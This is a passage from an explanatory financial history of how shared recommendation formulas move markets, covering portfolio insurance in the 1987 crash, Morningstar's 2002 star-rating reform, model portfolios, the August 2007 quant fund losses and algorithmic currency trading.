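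Portfolio insurers were not the only sellers. One mutual fund group sold about $500 million of shares in the first half hour to meet customer withdrawals rather than to follow a formula. Its sales made up a quarter of all trading in that period.

The specialists, the New York exchange's market makers, had buying power of at most $3 billion on the morning of October 19, and customers and firms sold $21 billion of shares during the day. As a group, the specialists were net buyers of $486 million of shares, though some were net sellers.

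After 2 pm the link between the stock and futures markets broke. The stock exchange's computerised order system was running late, so arbitrageurs could no longer count on selling shares at the price they saw. Many withdrew, which took buyers out of the futures market. Futures dropped to a discount of about 20 index points against shares, and investors who might have bought shares took the discount as a warning of further falls. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738. Futures ended the day down 29 per cent.

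Some portfolio insurers kept selling futures throughout, even though shares were selling at higher prices, because their clients had authorised them to trade only futures. This is strong evidence for the fifth link, forced selling, because anyone who cared about the price would have sold shares instead.

On Tuesday morning prices first jumped, then futures fell 27 per cent between 10 am and 12.15 pm. At their low, futures implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual index was just above 1,700. The Chicago exchange then suspended futures trading for fifty minutes, which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. Within 45 minutes the Dow rose 125 points. When futures trading reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

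The halt is the closest the episode comes to an experiment, because the engine's orders stopped and then resumed while the economic news stayed much the same. It was an imperfect experiment because the halt also removed the alarming futures price from investors' screens and left anyone who wanted to buy the market with only shares to buy. Several large companies were also announcing purchases of their own shares around that time, and these announcements started a lasting recovery that afternoon.

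The trouble also spread to firms that had nothing to do with portfolio insurance. On Monday the clearing houses, which guarantee futures and options trades, demanded $3 billion from their members. On Tuesday two firms waited until after 3 pm for $1.5 billion that Chicago's clearing house owed them. Banks began to restrict credit to trading firms. Before markets opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply money to the financial system, and the task force thought far worse consequences were a real possibility without this step. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, calls the episode a major systemic shock that severely impaired how markets worked.

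Clients did not follow the advice in full. The formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the week, but the insurers sold about $14 billion. At the third link, from advice to positions, the trades therefore matched the advice in direction but were only about half the recommended size.

### Were the sales large enough?

The task force concluded that news started the decline and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by a few institutions then drove it, with other traders adding to the pressure. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each portfolio insurer had judged the market's depth by ordinary days, when few others were selling. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this explanation the Cascade Theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The theory involves the same feedback of forced selling described earlier,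 except that the insurers' formula triggers the sales instead of margin calls.

Leland and Rubinstein (1988), in *Comments on the Market Crash*, thought portfolio insurers had sold too little to explain the crash. These insurers sold 0.2 per cent of the value of the American stock market on 19 October, and Leland and Rubinstein questioned whether selling one share in every 500 could bring prices down by 20 per cent. Other economists made similar calculations, and Brennan and Schwartz put the effect of portfolio insurance at about a hundredth of the actual fall. Leland and Rubinstein had sold portfolio insurance, so they had a stake in the answer, but their objection is serious. They also accepted that anyone who blames the crash on a few large traders, or on panic, has to give up the standard model of markets.

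Trading volume may be a better yardstick for the portfolio insurers' sales than the market's total value, since most shareholders do not trade on a given day. The sales were about a seventh of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded on the Monday of the crash. That makes them look substantial, but it does not show how far they moved the price.

Two years later, Gennotte and Leland (1990) offered a theory of how small sales could do great damage in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. They start from the fact that most investors learn about the value of shares partly by watching the price. A sale by a portfolio insurer contains no information about companies' prospects, but if other investors mistake it for a sale by an informed investor, they lower their estimate of what shares are worth and become less willing to buy.

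Portfolio insurers' sales push the price down much further if other investors lower their estimates of value as it falls. Suppose that the market stands at 100, that insurers sell $10 billion of shares, and that outside investors will buy $5 billion for each point by which the price is below their estimate. If these investors keep their estimate at 100, they will absorb the sales after a fall of 2 points. If they cut their estimate by 0.9 of a point for every point the price falls, they will not buy the full $10 billion until the price reaches 80, where their estimate is 82.

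The insurers' formula deepens the fall, because they sell more as the price drops. Suppose it adds $0.5 billion of sales for each point the price falls. If investors are confident and buy an extra $5 billion per point, the fall stops at 2.2 points. If they are wary and buy only an extra $0.5 billion per point, purchases never catch up with sales, and the price keeps falling until something else stops it. The price can also drop suddenly in Gennotte and Leland's model, even when relatively few investors are hedging.

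Some of what happened fits the theory. On Monday and Tuesday, investors read the futures discount as a forecast, although much of it came from formula selling. It follows that insurers could have limited the damage by announcing their sales in advance and making clear that they were not trading on information. But the traders who sold ahead of the insurers already knew this, and they sold because they knew the insurers' sales were coming. Announcing a sale in advance helps if those who hear about it have the money and time to buy, and bargain hunters in October 1987 had little time to work out what shares were worth.

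Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate how far the portfolio insurers' sales would have lowered prices. They argue that economists are wrong to apply price impact measured in single shares to the whole market, where trades arrive much faster. By their estimate, one day in the whole market corresponds to about 225 days in an ordinary large share, so selling 5 per cent of a day's volume of index futures is like selling 5 per cent of an ordinary share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They measured price impact on more than 400,000 orders from 2001 to 2005, in which institutions moved portfolios from one manager to another, and scaled the result up to the whole market. On this basis, the insurers' sales of $13.75 billion, two thirds of a normal day's volume in shares and futures combined, would have lowered prices by 17 per cent. The Dow fell by 32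 per cent from Wednesday morning to Tuesday's low.

On this estimate the insurers caused about half the fall, and market breakdowns or news may explain the rest. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that price impact grows in proportion to the size of a sale. Other models, including those in which it grows more slowly, give 2 per cent at most. The method also predicts a fall of 46 per cent for the last week of October 1929, against an actual fall of 25 per cent, so its errors are large in both directions. Kyle, like the product's inventors, had a personal connection to the subject, since he had worked on the task force's staff.

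The crash of 1929 is an argument in the dispute because it happened without portfolio insurance. Bruce Jacobs, a fund manager and persistent critic of the product, replied in Derivatives Strategy (2000) that investors in 1929 had bought on margin, and that their forced sales were of the same magnitude as the insurers' in 1987. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, the 1929 sales were about twice as large relative to the market, at 1.36 per cent of its value against 0.63 per cent in 1987. The 1929 crash shows that a market can crash without selling by formula, but it leaves open whether forced selling is what the two crashes had in common.

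### The falls abroad

Evidence from other countries is the hardest to reconcile with the Brady Commission's account. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets, most of which had little or no portfolio insurance. Nineteen fell by more than 20 per cent that month. In local currencies, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Several Asian markets dropped on 19 October before New York opened.

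The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems, because those Asian markets opened after New York had already fallen by a tenth in three days. Portfolio insurers sold on each of those days, and investors around the world took their lead from New York. It is harder to explain why markets in countries without portfolio insurance fell further than the US market. If selling by formula had been the main cause everywhere, prices should have fallen most where that selling took place.

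Checking whether the fall reversed helps to separate selling pressure from news. The Dow began the week at about 2,500 and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 later in the year, a lasting loss of 20 to 24 per cent, much like the falls Roll found abroad. Monday's close was about a tenth below that range, and the market recovered the difference within days. The evidence for the fourth link, price pressure, is therefore strong for that last tenth and for the violent swings of Monday and Tuesday, but much weaker for the lasting part of the fall. Gennotte and Leland's mechanism could account for some of the lasting loss if investors who had lowered their estimates were slow to raise them again. *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash* (Wigmore, 1998) similarly concludes that the public, foreigners and institutions sold in panic because shares were overvalued and interest rates were rising, and that portfolio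 insurance then overwhelmed the specialists.

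## Morningstar's fund ratings and the rule change of June 2002

In June 2002, the research company Morningstar changed the formula behind its star ratings for American mutual funds. Savers kept following the stars as before, so any otherwise unexplained break in the pattern of share prices probably came from the change in formula. This makes it a cleaner test of a recommendation engine's influence than the fifty-minute trading halt of October 1987, which tested what happens when such an engine stops.

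### How Morningstar awarded the stars

Morningstar began rating mutual funds in 1985. Its public formula ranks funds by their returns over the past three, five and ten years, with small adjustments for volatility and costs. The top 10 per cent get five stars, the next 22.5 per cent four, the middle 35 per cent three, the next 22.5 per cent two and the bottom 10 per cent one. For a fund with a ten-year record, the three periods count for 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the rating. Because the periods overlap, the latest three years carry 53 per cent of the weight (0.2 + 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 3/10).

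Until June 2002 Morningstar ranked all American share funds on a single list. Most of these funds have to stick to one of nine styles, which Morningstar defines by company size (small, medium or large) and by whether the shares are value (they look cheap), growth (the company should expand quickly) or a blend of the two. Funds of the same style own many of the same shares, so they do well or badly together, and under the old formula they also gained and lost stars together.

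Suppose there are 900 funds, 100 in each style, and the top 10%, or 90 funds, get five stars. If small value stocks have done very well for three years, 50 of the 90 might be small value funds and none might be large growth funds. Savers who spread $1 billion evenly across the five-star funds would put about $556 million into small value funds.

After the boom in technology shares ended in March 2000, the ratings of large growth funds collapsed. Their managers complained that the stars reflected how their style had performed and hardly reflected their own work. Don Phillips, a managing director of Morningstar, told the *New York Times*, "Two years ago, every growth fund looked wonderful. . . Now, none does." From the end of June 2002, Morningstar ranked each fund only against others of its own style. In the example, every style now has ten five-star funds and receives about $111 million of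 the billion.

### What savers did with the stars

*Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (Ben-David, Li and colleagues, 2020), later accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies*, followed 3,305 share funds from 1991 to 2018. Such funds owned 9 per cent of the American stock market in 1991 and about 30 per cent from 2005. Five-star funds took in new money worth 2 to 3 per cent of their assets every month, while one-star funds lost 1.5 to 2 per cent.

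Good returns also earn stars, so savers might have been chasing returns rather than ratings. The four economists therefore compared funds after allowing for their returns over the previous 36 months. An extra star still brought in new money equal to 0.37 per cent of a fund's assets each month before the reform and 0.48 per cent after it, so savers followed the stars at least as closely under the new formula.

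Managers usually use new money to buy more of what the fund already owns, and they have to sell when investors withdraw. These trades contain no information about the companies, but when flows led funds to increase their combined holding of a share by 1 per cent, its price rose by about 0.6 per cent that month. The rise disappeared over the next one to two years.

A change in one fund's rating can have little effect on a share price. The typical share has 132 funds among its owners, and the largest of them holds about 3 per cent of the company. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that, even on generous assumptions, a change in this largest fund's rating would move the price by only 0.3 per cent. The effect can be large only if many owners of the same share gain or lose stars together, as they did under the old formula.

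### Price pressure on whole styles

Under the old formula, when a style did well, its funds gained stars and attracted money. Their managers then bought more stocks of that style, which raised prices and improved the funds' records further. When a style did poorly, the same cycle ran in reverse.

To measure it, Ben-David and colleagues ranked the nine styles each month by how much their ratings had recently improved, then tracked the most upgraded style against the most downgraded one for three years. The table gives the monthly gap between them in percentage points.

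| Months after ranking | Flows, before reform | Flows, after reform | Returns, before reform | Returns, after reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1.14 | 0.09 | 0.76 | −0.07 |
| 7–12 | 0.92 | −0.09 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| 13–24 | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 25–36 | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.58 | 0.04 |

Before the reform, the upgraded style outperformed the downgraded one by about 7 per cent in the first year and underperformed it by about 7 per cent in the third. The estimate of 0.39 for months 7 to 12 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the early gain and late loss are clear. If savers had identified better companies, the gain should have lasted. After the reform, the differences between the two styles in flows and returns nearly disappeared.

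Within each style, the economists also compared the shares that mutual funds owned most heavily, at about 31 per cent of the company, with those they owned least, at about 12 per cent. Before June 2002, the heavily owned shares rose and fell more with the ratings, as they should if the explanation is correct. Afterwards, neither group responded to the ratings.

After the reform, the average monthly performance gap between the best and worst investment styles narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 3.0.

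After the reform, about as many people followed Morningstar's advice as before, and they followed it as readily. But the orders that the advice produced became less correlated, which lowered ρ in the earlier formula for the combined orders of many funds. A monoculture can therefore be nearly harmless to prices if the shared engine spreads its recommendations across the market, and a small change in a formula can determine whether it does.

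### The months around the change

The evidence so far compares two long periods, and much else changed between the 1990s and the 2010s. Ben-David and colleagues looked more closely by calculating what rating each fund would have received in December 2001 under the new rule. By this calculation, small value funds would lose the most and large growth funds would gain the most. When the rule took effect, the average rating fell by about 0.4 stars for small value funds and rose by about as much for large growth funds.

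From January to June 2002, small value shares beat the average style by 2.6 per cent a month, and large growth shares trailed it by 1.9 per cent. From July to December, small value shares trailed the average by 0.5 per cent a month, and large growth shares beat it by 0.3 per cent. Fund flows also changed abruptly between June and July.

The economists used the first six months to estimate price impact. Inflows as a share of assets were 22.4 percentage points higher for small value funds than for large growth funds. Mutual funds owned 22.8 per cent of the market, so the difference in buying was about 5.1 per cent of the shares. Returns differed by 27.2 percentage points, and dividing this by 5.1 gives 5.3, meaning that buying 1 per cent of a style's shares raises their price by 5.3 per cent.

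That is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the entire gap in returns to fund flows. Technology companies were still out of favour in early 2002, and small value shares might well have beaten them without the effect of the star ratings. The figure does fall between other economists' estimates of 2 to 4 for single shares and 5.3 to 7.1 for the whole market. This order makes sense because an investor who thinks one small value share has become expensive can easily switch to another, but has fewer substitutes for the whole style.

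Morningstar had announced the change months in advance, so a speculator who knew the formula could have sold small value shares in the spring, as hedge funds had sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. There is little sign that anyone did so on a large scale, since those shares kept outperforming until the end of June.

### Rival explanations

The most serious rival explanation is the end of the dot-com boom. The reform was a response to it, so the timing was not random, and the gap between styles might have narrowed anyway. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the exact month had nothing to do with share prices. Paul Kaplan, who designed the new formula, became Morningstar's head of research only in February 2001, almost a year after the peak. Ben-David and colleagues also excluded the four years around the reform, from mid-2000 to mid-2004, and the monthly gap between the best and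 worst styles still narrowed by 2.1 points.

Dropping those years is a weaker test than it seems, because the "before" period still includes the late 1990s, when technology shares outperformed the rest of the market. The sudden break in mid-2002 is better evidence that the fading technology boom doesn't explain the change. A fading boom should have narrowed the gap between the styles' returns gradually, and company profits in the affected styles showed no jump that could explain an abrupt change.

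The economists repeated the exercise for every other year in their data and found no comparable break, which suggests that the winners of early 2002 were not simply due for a worse half-year, as winners often are. The other reforms of the period don't fit either. The New York exchange adopted decimal prices in early 2001 and automatic quotes in 2003, both outside the window. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law, passed in July 2002, but studies found that its effects on prices were much smaller and unrelated to style.

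Hedge funds, banks, insurers and pension funds traded the affected styles much as before, and only the group that includes most mutual funds stopped abruptly. Even among shares of similar size and valuation, those held by funds about to lose stars did worse after June than those held by funds about to gain them. This makes it hard to argue that investors merely lost interest in small value companies that summer.

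### The decline of momentum profits

If the stars pushed winning styles further up, they should also have raised the returns of momentum, a strategy that buys the shares that have risen most over the past year and bets against those that have fallen most. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*, using data from 1987 to 2018. They built 49 strategies, each based on a factor, which is a trait shared by many shares, such as cheapness or recent gains. Five were forms of momentum.

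Nearly all such strategies became less profitable after 2002, but the momentum group's monthly returns fell by 0.53 percentage points more than the rest. Morningstar had changed the rule only for American funds, so momentum abroad served as a comparison. Momentum's monthly returns fell by about 0.09 points across 30 other countries, and by 0.54 points more than that in the United States.

Momentum strategies crashed in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, which could explain part of this result. Leaving out those months reduced the lowest estimate to 0.239 percentage points a month, or nearly 3 per cent a year. Ben-David and colleagues regard the reform as only one cause of the decline. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because different momentum strategies tend to gain and lose money in the same months and the statistical test does not account for that.

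Before the reform, the tenth of American share funds with the best returns over the past year went on to beat the worst tenth by 2.9 per cent a quarter. Afterwards the gap disappeared. Part of what had looked like fund managers' skill was probably the effect of good ratings, which attracted money that pushed up the prices of the shares the funds held.

### Model portfolios

The closest modern counterpart to the stars is the model portfolio, a list of funds and the proportion to hold in each. Large asset managers publish model portfolios, and financial advisers copy them for their clients. The funds are increasingly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange like company shares.

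Morningstar's *Your Advisor Is Not Choosing Your Holdings, and That's OK* (2026) counts $934 billion in models supplied by outside firms at the end of March 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, accounted for $308 billion. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock's $220B Model Machine Stays Bullish on Stocks* (2026) gives an estimate of $3 trillion for all model portfolios, about 22 per cent of all the money in ETFs. Nobody knows the exact total, because advisers can follow a model without its publisher knowing.

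When BlackRock changes a model, it emails a trade notice to advisers who have signed up, and they decide whether to trade. An automated adviser uses software to choose and adjust a client's funds, with no human adviser making that decision.

Brogaard, Gerasimova and Liu (2021), in *Advising the Advisors*, found that an ETF attracted 1.10 percentage points more new money per month after a provider added it to a model. Providers might have been choosing funds that were about to become popular anyway, so the paper also examined F-Squared Investments, which closed all 19 of its models in 2015 after regulators charged it with fraud. As with the change to Morningstar's star ratings, the closures changed recommendations for reasons unrelated to the merits of the funds. In the six months after an ETF dropped out of these models, it took in 6.25 percentage points less than similar funds that other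 models held.

Recent changes to BlackRock's model portfolios have moved money within days, whereas Morningstar's star ratings took months. In May 2025 BlackRock's models added an AI share fund with less than $150 million, which then grew to $7 billion, according to ETF Trends' *BlackRock Model Portfolios Drive Factor Rotation, Save Systematic Bond ETF*. The newsletter Briefs reports that after a change in 2026, more than $12 billion entered BlackRock's main S&P 500 fund in one day while about $10 billion left its more specialised funds. In November 2026 BlackRock raised the models' tilt towards shares from 1 to 3 per cent, and more than $6 billion went into two of its ETFs in two days, according to EconoTimes' *BlackRock Lifts Equity Overweight to 3% in $300 Billion-Plus Model Portfolios* (2026).

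Copying can then spread beyond the models' followers. Rosenbluth (2026), in *BlackRock's Model Shift*, describes little-known funds that grew to a billion dollars or more in a few days because of the models. Other advisers then noticed these funds and added more money. The initial inflows are correlated trading, and the later ones may be herding. An adviser who sees a fund grow suddenly could easily mistake one publisher's decision for the independent judgement of thousands of advisers.

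These reports measure flows into funds, and the effect of those flows on share prices is much less certain. If $1 billion moves from a momentum fund to an S&P 500 fund and 40 per cent of the two portfolios overlap, only $600 million of shares have to be sold and the same amount bought. Financial Planning's *Wall Street creates $3T whale in model portfolio boom* quotes the ETF researcher Ben Johnson saying that ETFs allow model managers to make large trades without disturbing the underlying markets "in most instances".

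*Ponzi Funds* (2024) finds that flows into ETFs push up the prices of the shares they own, and that investors then chase the gains. It estimates that $500 million a day moves between ETFs for this reason. Morningstar's old formula produced the same loop, and a manager of model portfolios who favours recent winners could reinforce it. Whether changes to model portfolios have done so is an open question.

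Price impact could matter more as the models move into assets that rarely trade. Of 29 providers that Morningstar surveyed, 69 per cent already include private investments, such as loans to unlisted companies, or plan to within three years. Most prefer to hold them through interval funds, which buy back investors' stakes only at set times and in limited amounts. If a publisher cut such a fund from its model, the advisers who received the notice could not all sell at once.

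## The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds lost heavily within days of one another, even though such funds build their own recommendation engines and keep them secret, so their trades should differ more than those of savers who all follow Morningstar's stars. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30 per cent that week, and Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund had lost about 20 per cent in the month to 10 August. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when much of the damage occurred. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible under standard risk models.

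The fullest account comes from two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not see the funds' trades. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy on public share prices and inferred from its losses what kind of selling could have caused them. A second paper with the same title (Khandani and Lo, 2008) used records of about 800 million anonymous trades to date the selling more precisely.

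### How a long-short fund uses factors

A long-short fund buys the shares that its model ranks highest and sells short the ones it ranks lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later to return to the lender, which makes money if the price falls. If a fund owns $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short, a 5 per cent fall in the whole market should earn it about as much on the short positions as it loses on the shares it owns, so managers call it market-neutral. It profits only if the shares it bought do better than the ones it sold. The difference is usually small, so funds borrow to increase their profit from it.

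The ranking is based on factors such as cheapness or recent gains. Choosing shares this way, without forming a view of each company, is called factor investing. Khandani and Lo used five of the factors academics have studied most.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Book-to-market | Net assets in the company's accounts, relative to its share price |
| Earnings-to-price | Yearly profit per share, relative to the share price |
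| Cashflow-to-market | Cash from the year's business, relative to the company's market value |
| Price momentum | Return over the past year, leaving out the latest month |
| Earnings momentum | Growth in quarterly profit from a year earlier, relative to how much that growth usually varies |

Khandani and Lo built one portfolio for each factor. At the end of every month they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 by that factor, bought a dollar's worth of the top tenth and sold short a dollar's worth of the bottom tenth. Suppose company A has net assets of $40 a share and trades at $50, while company B has net assets of $10 a share and trades at $100. Their book-to-market ratios are 0.8 and 0.1, so the book-to-market portfolio would probably buy A and sell B short.

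A real fund would combine several factors and use a risk model to decide how much of each share to hold. A risk model is software that estimates which shares tend to move together.

### Why separate funds held similar portfolios

Funds that search the same price records tend to find the same patterns. Cheap shares had beaten expensive ones over long periods, and recent winners had kept outperforming for some months. Academics had published these results, so a new fund did not need to discover them. Many funds also bought their risk models from the same three suppliers, MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT. Two managers could start with different lists of favourite shares and end up with similar portfolios, because they used the same software to decide which traits to hold more of and which to avoid.

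The overlap went beyond hedge funds. Managers who picked shares by reading company accounts looked at many of the same ratios. A newer product, the 130/30 fund, bought $130 million of shares and sold $30 million short for every $100 million clients invested, usually with a quantitative model. These funds held about $75 billion in 2007, and Khandani and Lo expected them to short the same shares as the hedge funds, for the same reasons.

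The losses came from crowding, which can happen without herding. Each fund could have arrived at similar positions through its own research, even if that research was poor. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If one large fund closed its positions quickly, odd-numbered shares would fall, even-numbered shares would rise, and every other fund using the strategy would lose money.

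### Reading the week from public prices

Khandani and Lo's main instrument was a contrarian strategy, which buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. With N shares, the amount it holds in each is

holding = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

A negative holding is a short position. If four shares returned +3, +1, −1 and −3 per cent, the strategy would short three times as much of the first as of the second, and buy three times as much of the fourth as of the third.

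A strategy of buying yesterday's losing stocks does roughly what a market maker does, since it buys what others have been selling. It normally makes money because part of any day's price movement comes from impatient traders and soon reverses. It loses money when those stocks keep falling, for example when somebody takes several days to sell a large portfolio. Its losses are therefore a sign of sustained one-way trading.

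The table gives the strategy's results for the week. The daily version covers most American shares, and the next column shows the same returns with leverage of 8 to 1. This ratio counts bought and shorted shares together, so $25 million of a fund's own money supports $100 million of each. Without extra borrowing, the ratio is 2 to 1. The last column shows a faster version that trades S&P 1500 shares every five minutes, with results given as averages per trade in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

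| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Daily strategy | Daily strategy at 8 to 1 | Five-minute strategy (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% | −1.3 |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% | −1.1 |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% | −18.7 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% | −9.8 |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% | −4.4 |

The simulated daily strategy lost 6.85 per cent in three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns. With 8-to-1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of the fund's capital. The simulations ignore trading costs, and no real fund traded exactly this way, but the size and timing of the losses resemble those the funds reported.

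The losses also varied with company size. Over the three days the strategy gained 2.5 per cent on the smallest tenth of companies, lost 3.5 per cent on the largest tenth, and lost 8 to 9 per cent on several groups in between. Large quantitative funds would have concentrated on these middle groups, because shares in the smallest companies are too hard to trade in bulk and those in the largest offered little profit.

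### The two bursts of selling

The five factor portfolios suggest that the selling started earlier. The three that favour cheap shares had been drifting down since the beginning of July, while the two momentum portfolios rose. Because prices can drift for many reasons, Khandani and Lo also checked trading volume. Factor funds hold the shares at the very top and bottom of the factor rankings, so if they were closing their positions, trading in those shares should have been unusually heavy. Before July 2007 the rankings had always explained less than 5 per cent of the differences in trading volume between shares, but in early August they explained more than 10 per cent.

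This is the most direct evidence in either paper because it comes from actual trades. Bad news about mortgages might explain some of the heavy trading in cheap financial shares, but not the quick recovery that followed.

Khandani and Lo used five-minute prices to time two separate unwinds, bursts in which somebody closed a large set of positions. At about 10.45 am on Wednesday 1 August, the book-to-market and earnings-to-price portfolios suddenly fell while the other three gained a little. Trading was back to normal by about 11.30. Whoever was selling had probably favoured the first two factors and bet against the others.

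The larger burst began when the market opened on Monday 6 August, lasted until about 1 pm and was strongest among financial companies. That day the five-minute strategy lost 8.1 basis points a trade on shares at the extremes of the earnings-momentum ranking and 6.5 on those at the extremes of book-to-market, but only 1.3 across all shares. The daily strategy showed a gain for Monday, so the 2007 paper put the start of the losses on Tuesday.

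### The missing market makers and the rebound

Wednesday, 8 August, was much worse. The five-minute strategy lost 18.7 basis points a trade, after gaining between 3.6 and 7.1 every day in the last week of July. It traded about 76 times a day, so it lost roughly 14 per cent in total. It lost money in every industry and in companies of every size.

Yet trading in the shares that factor funds hold was not much heavier on Wednesday than on Monday or Tuesday, except among momentum shares. Khandani and Lo therefore suspect that the change came from the buyers. In the years before 2007, hedge funds had become unofficial market makers, using fast programs to buy falling shares and sell rising ones. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists were required to keep trading when prices moved against them, but hedge funds could stop at any moment. Some probably did after losing money on Monday and Tuesday,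 so each remaining sale moved the price further. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory predicts this loss of market depth.

The price impact estimates only partly support this account. By 26 July a trade of a given size moved prices about 1.5 times as much as on 2 July, so the market had thinned well before the crisis week. Price impact next rose suddenly on Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal.

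Prices also reversed on Friday. The daily strategy gained 5.92 per cent, and by Monday evening all five factor portfolios were within 2 per cent of their values on the morning of 8 August. A trader who took up the contrarian positions at the end of 8 August and held them for five days would have earned 8.2 per cent without extra borrowing. Nearly all of the fall reversed quickly, compared with only about the last tenth in the 1987 crash. The evidence for price pressure, the fourth link, is therefore much stronger than in 1987, since real news about companies would have left prices lower.

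Borrowing determined who benefited from the recovery. At 8-to-1 leverage, a fund that kept all its positions would have finished the week down 1.7 per cent, based on the sum of its daily returns. One that halved its positions on Thursday night would have finished down about 13.5 per cent. Lenders or internal risk limits forced many funds to sell.

### What nobody outside the funds knows

Khandani and Lo can't say who sold first or why. Two Bear Stearns funds that invested in mortgages had collapsed in June, and another hedge fund, Sowood, had lost more than half its value in July. Funds take several business days to value their holdings after a month ends, so many managers would have seen the full extent of July's losses in early August. A firm with bad mortgage investments might then have sold shares because they were easiest to sell. Alternatively, several managers may have decided to take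 less risk without realising how many others held the same portfolio.

Both explanations fit the same prices, but they differ on the role of forced selling, the fifth link. A margin call might have started the episode under the first explanation, whereas under the second the initial sales were voluntary and only the later ones were forced.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. Stein described this uncertainty, in which a fund cannot tell how many others are in the same trade.

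### Similar algorithms in the currency market

Computers were also taking over much of currency trading in these years, with better results. For *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) had data that Khandani and Lo lacked on whether a person or a computer made each trade. The data came from EBS, an electronic platform on which banks trade currencies with one another and with some hedge funds. They cover trading between the euro, the dollar and the yen from late 2003, when computers had just begun trading there, to the end of 2007. By then a computer was on at least one side of about 60 per cent of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80 per cent of euro-yen trading.

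The economists could not see the algorithms, so they measured their similarity by who traded with whom. Two computers that are both placing orders to buy euros at the same moment can't trade with each other, so computers running similar algorithms should trade with one another less often than chance would predict. In the formula below, the first letter of each term shows who posted a price and the second shows who accepted it, with H for a human and C for a computer. HC, for example, is the volume traded when a computer accepted a human's price.

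R = (HC / CC) ÷ (HH / CH)

Suppose computers post 40 per cent of the prices and accept 40 per cent of them. If traders meet at random, every 100 trades will consist of 36 of type HH, 24 each of HC and CH, and 16 of CC. Both ratios are then 1.5, and R is 1. If the computers' orders are often on the same side, CC might fall to 8. HC and CH would rise to 32 each, HH would fall to 28, and R would be about 4.6.

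In a 2013 manuscript of the study, Chaboud and colleagues report that R was above 1 on more than 95 per cent of days for all three currency pairs. They take this as a sign that computers' strategies were more alike than people's. R cannot prove this, because people also trade with one another less than expected when R is high, as the fall in HH from 36 to 28 shows, so similar strategies among people could have produced the same figure. The economists favour their own reading because traders told them that only a few computer strategies existed in those years. R was also highest for euro-yen, where many computers were trading for the same profit.

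That profit came from triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs 120 yen, a euro should cost 180 yen. If it sells for 181, a trader can turn $1.50 into a euro, the euro into 181 yen, and the yen into $1.508. Real gaps are far smaller and last for seconds. In 2003 and 2004, a gap worth at least one basis point existed about 0.5 per cent of the time, but by 2007 this had fallen to 0.03 per cent.

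Computers making similar trades seem to have helped close these gaps. A typical increase in R reduced the time with a profitable gap of any size by an estimated 1.5 seconds per minute, compared with only 0.2 seconds for a typical increase in computers' share of trading. The first figure looks too large, since such gaps usually existed for only one or two seconds a minute. The method also assumes that the underlying relationship between computer trading and gaps stayed the same for four years. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because several computers trading on the same pricing error should correct it faster than one.

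In the 2009 version of their study, Chaboud and colleagues tested whether computer trading made exchange rates more volatile. A simple comparison would be misleading, since computers may trade more on volatile days. They therefore used the proportion of trading floors equipped for computer trading, because the equipment takes months to install and so can't be a response to one day's prices. The simple comparison had linked more computer trading to higher volatility. After this correction, the link was negative for every currency pair, though mostly too weak to distinguish from zero. A typical month's growth in computers' share of trading would have lowered yearly euro-dollar volatility from about 6.8 to 6.7 per cent. Because the equipment figures covered only two years and changed once a month, the test gives stronger evidence against a large increase in volatility than for a small decrease.

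The 2013 manuscript examined whether one five-second price movement helped predict the next, a sign that prices were overshooting or adjusting slowly. Such predictability became rarer as computers' share grew, and R had no clear effect on it. The published paper concludes that similar strategies did not harm the market, "at least not on average".

On 16 August 2007, a week after the share funds' losses, the yen jumped against the dollar twice, at about 6 am and noon in New York. Both times, trading programs as a group sold dollars heavily, while human traders' orders to buy and sell dollars nearly cancelled out. Traders blamed the carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at low interest and put the money into currencies that pay more. When the yen rises, their debts grow, and they rush to buy yen to repay them.

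### Leverage, depth and capacity

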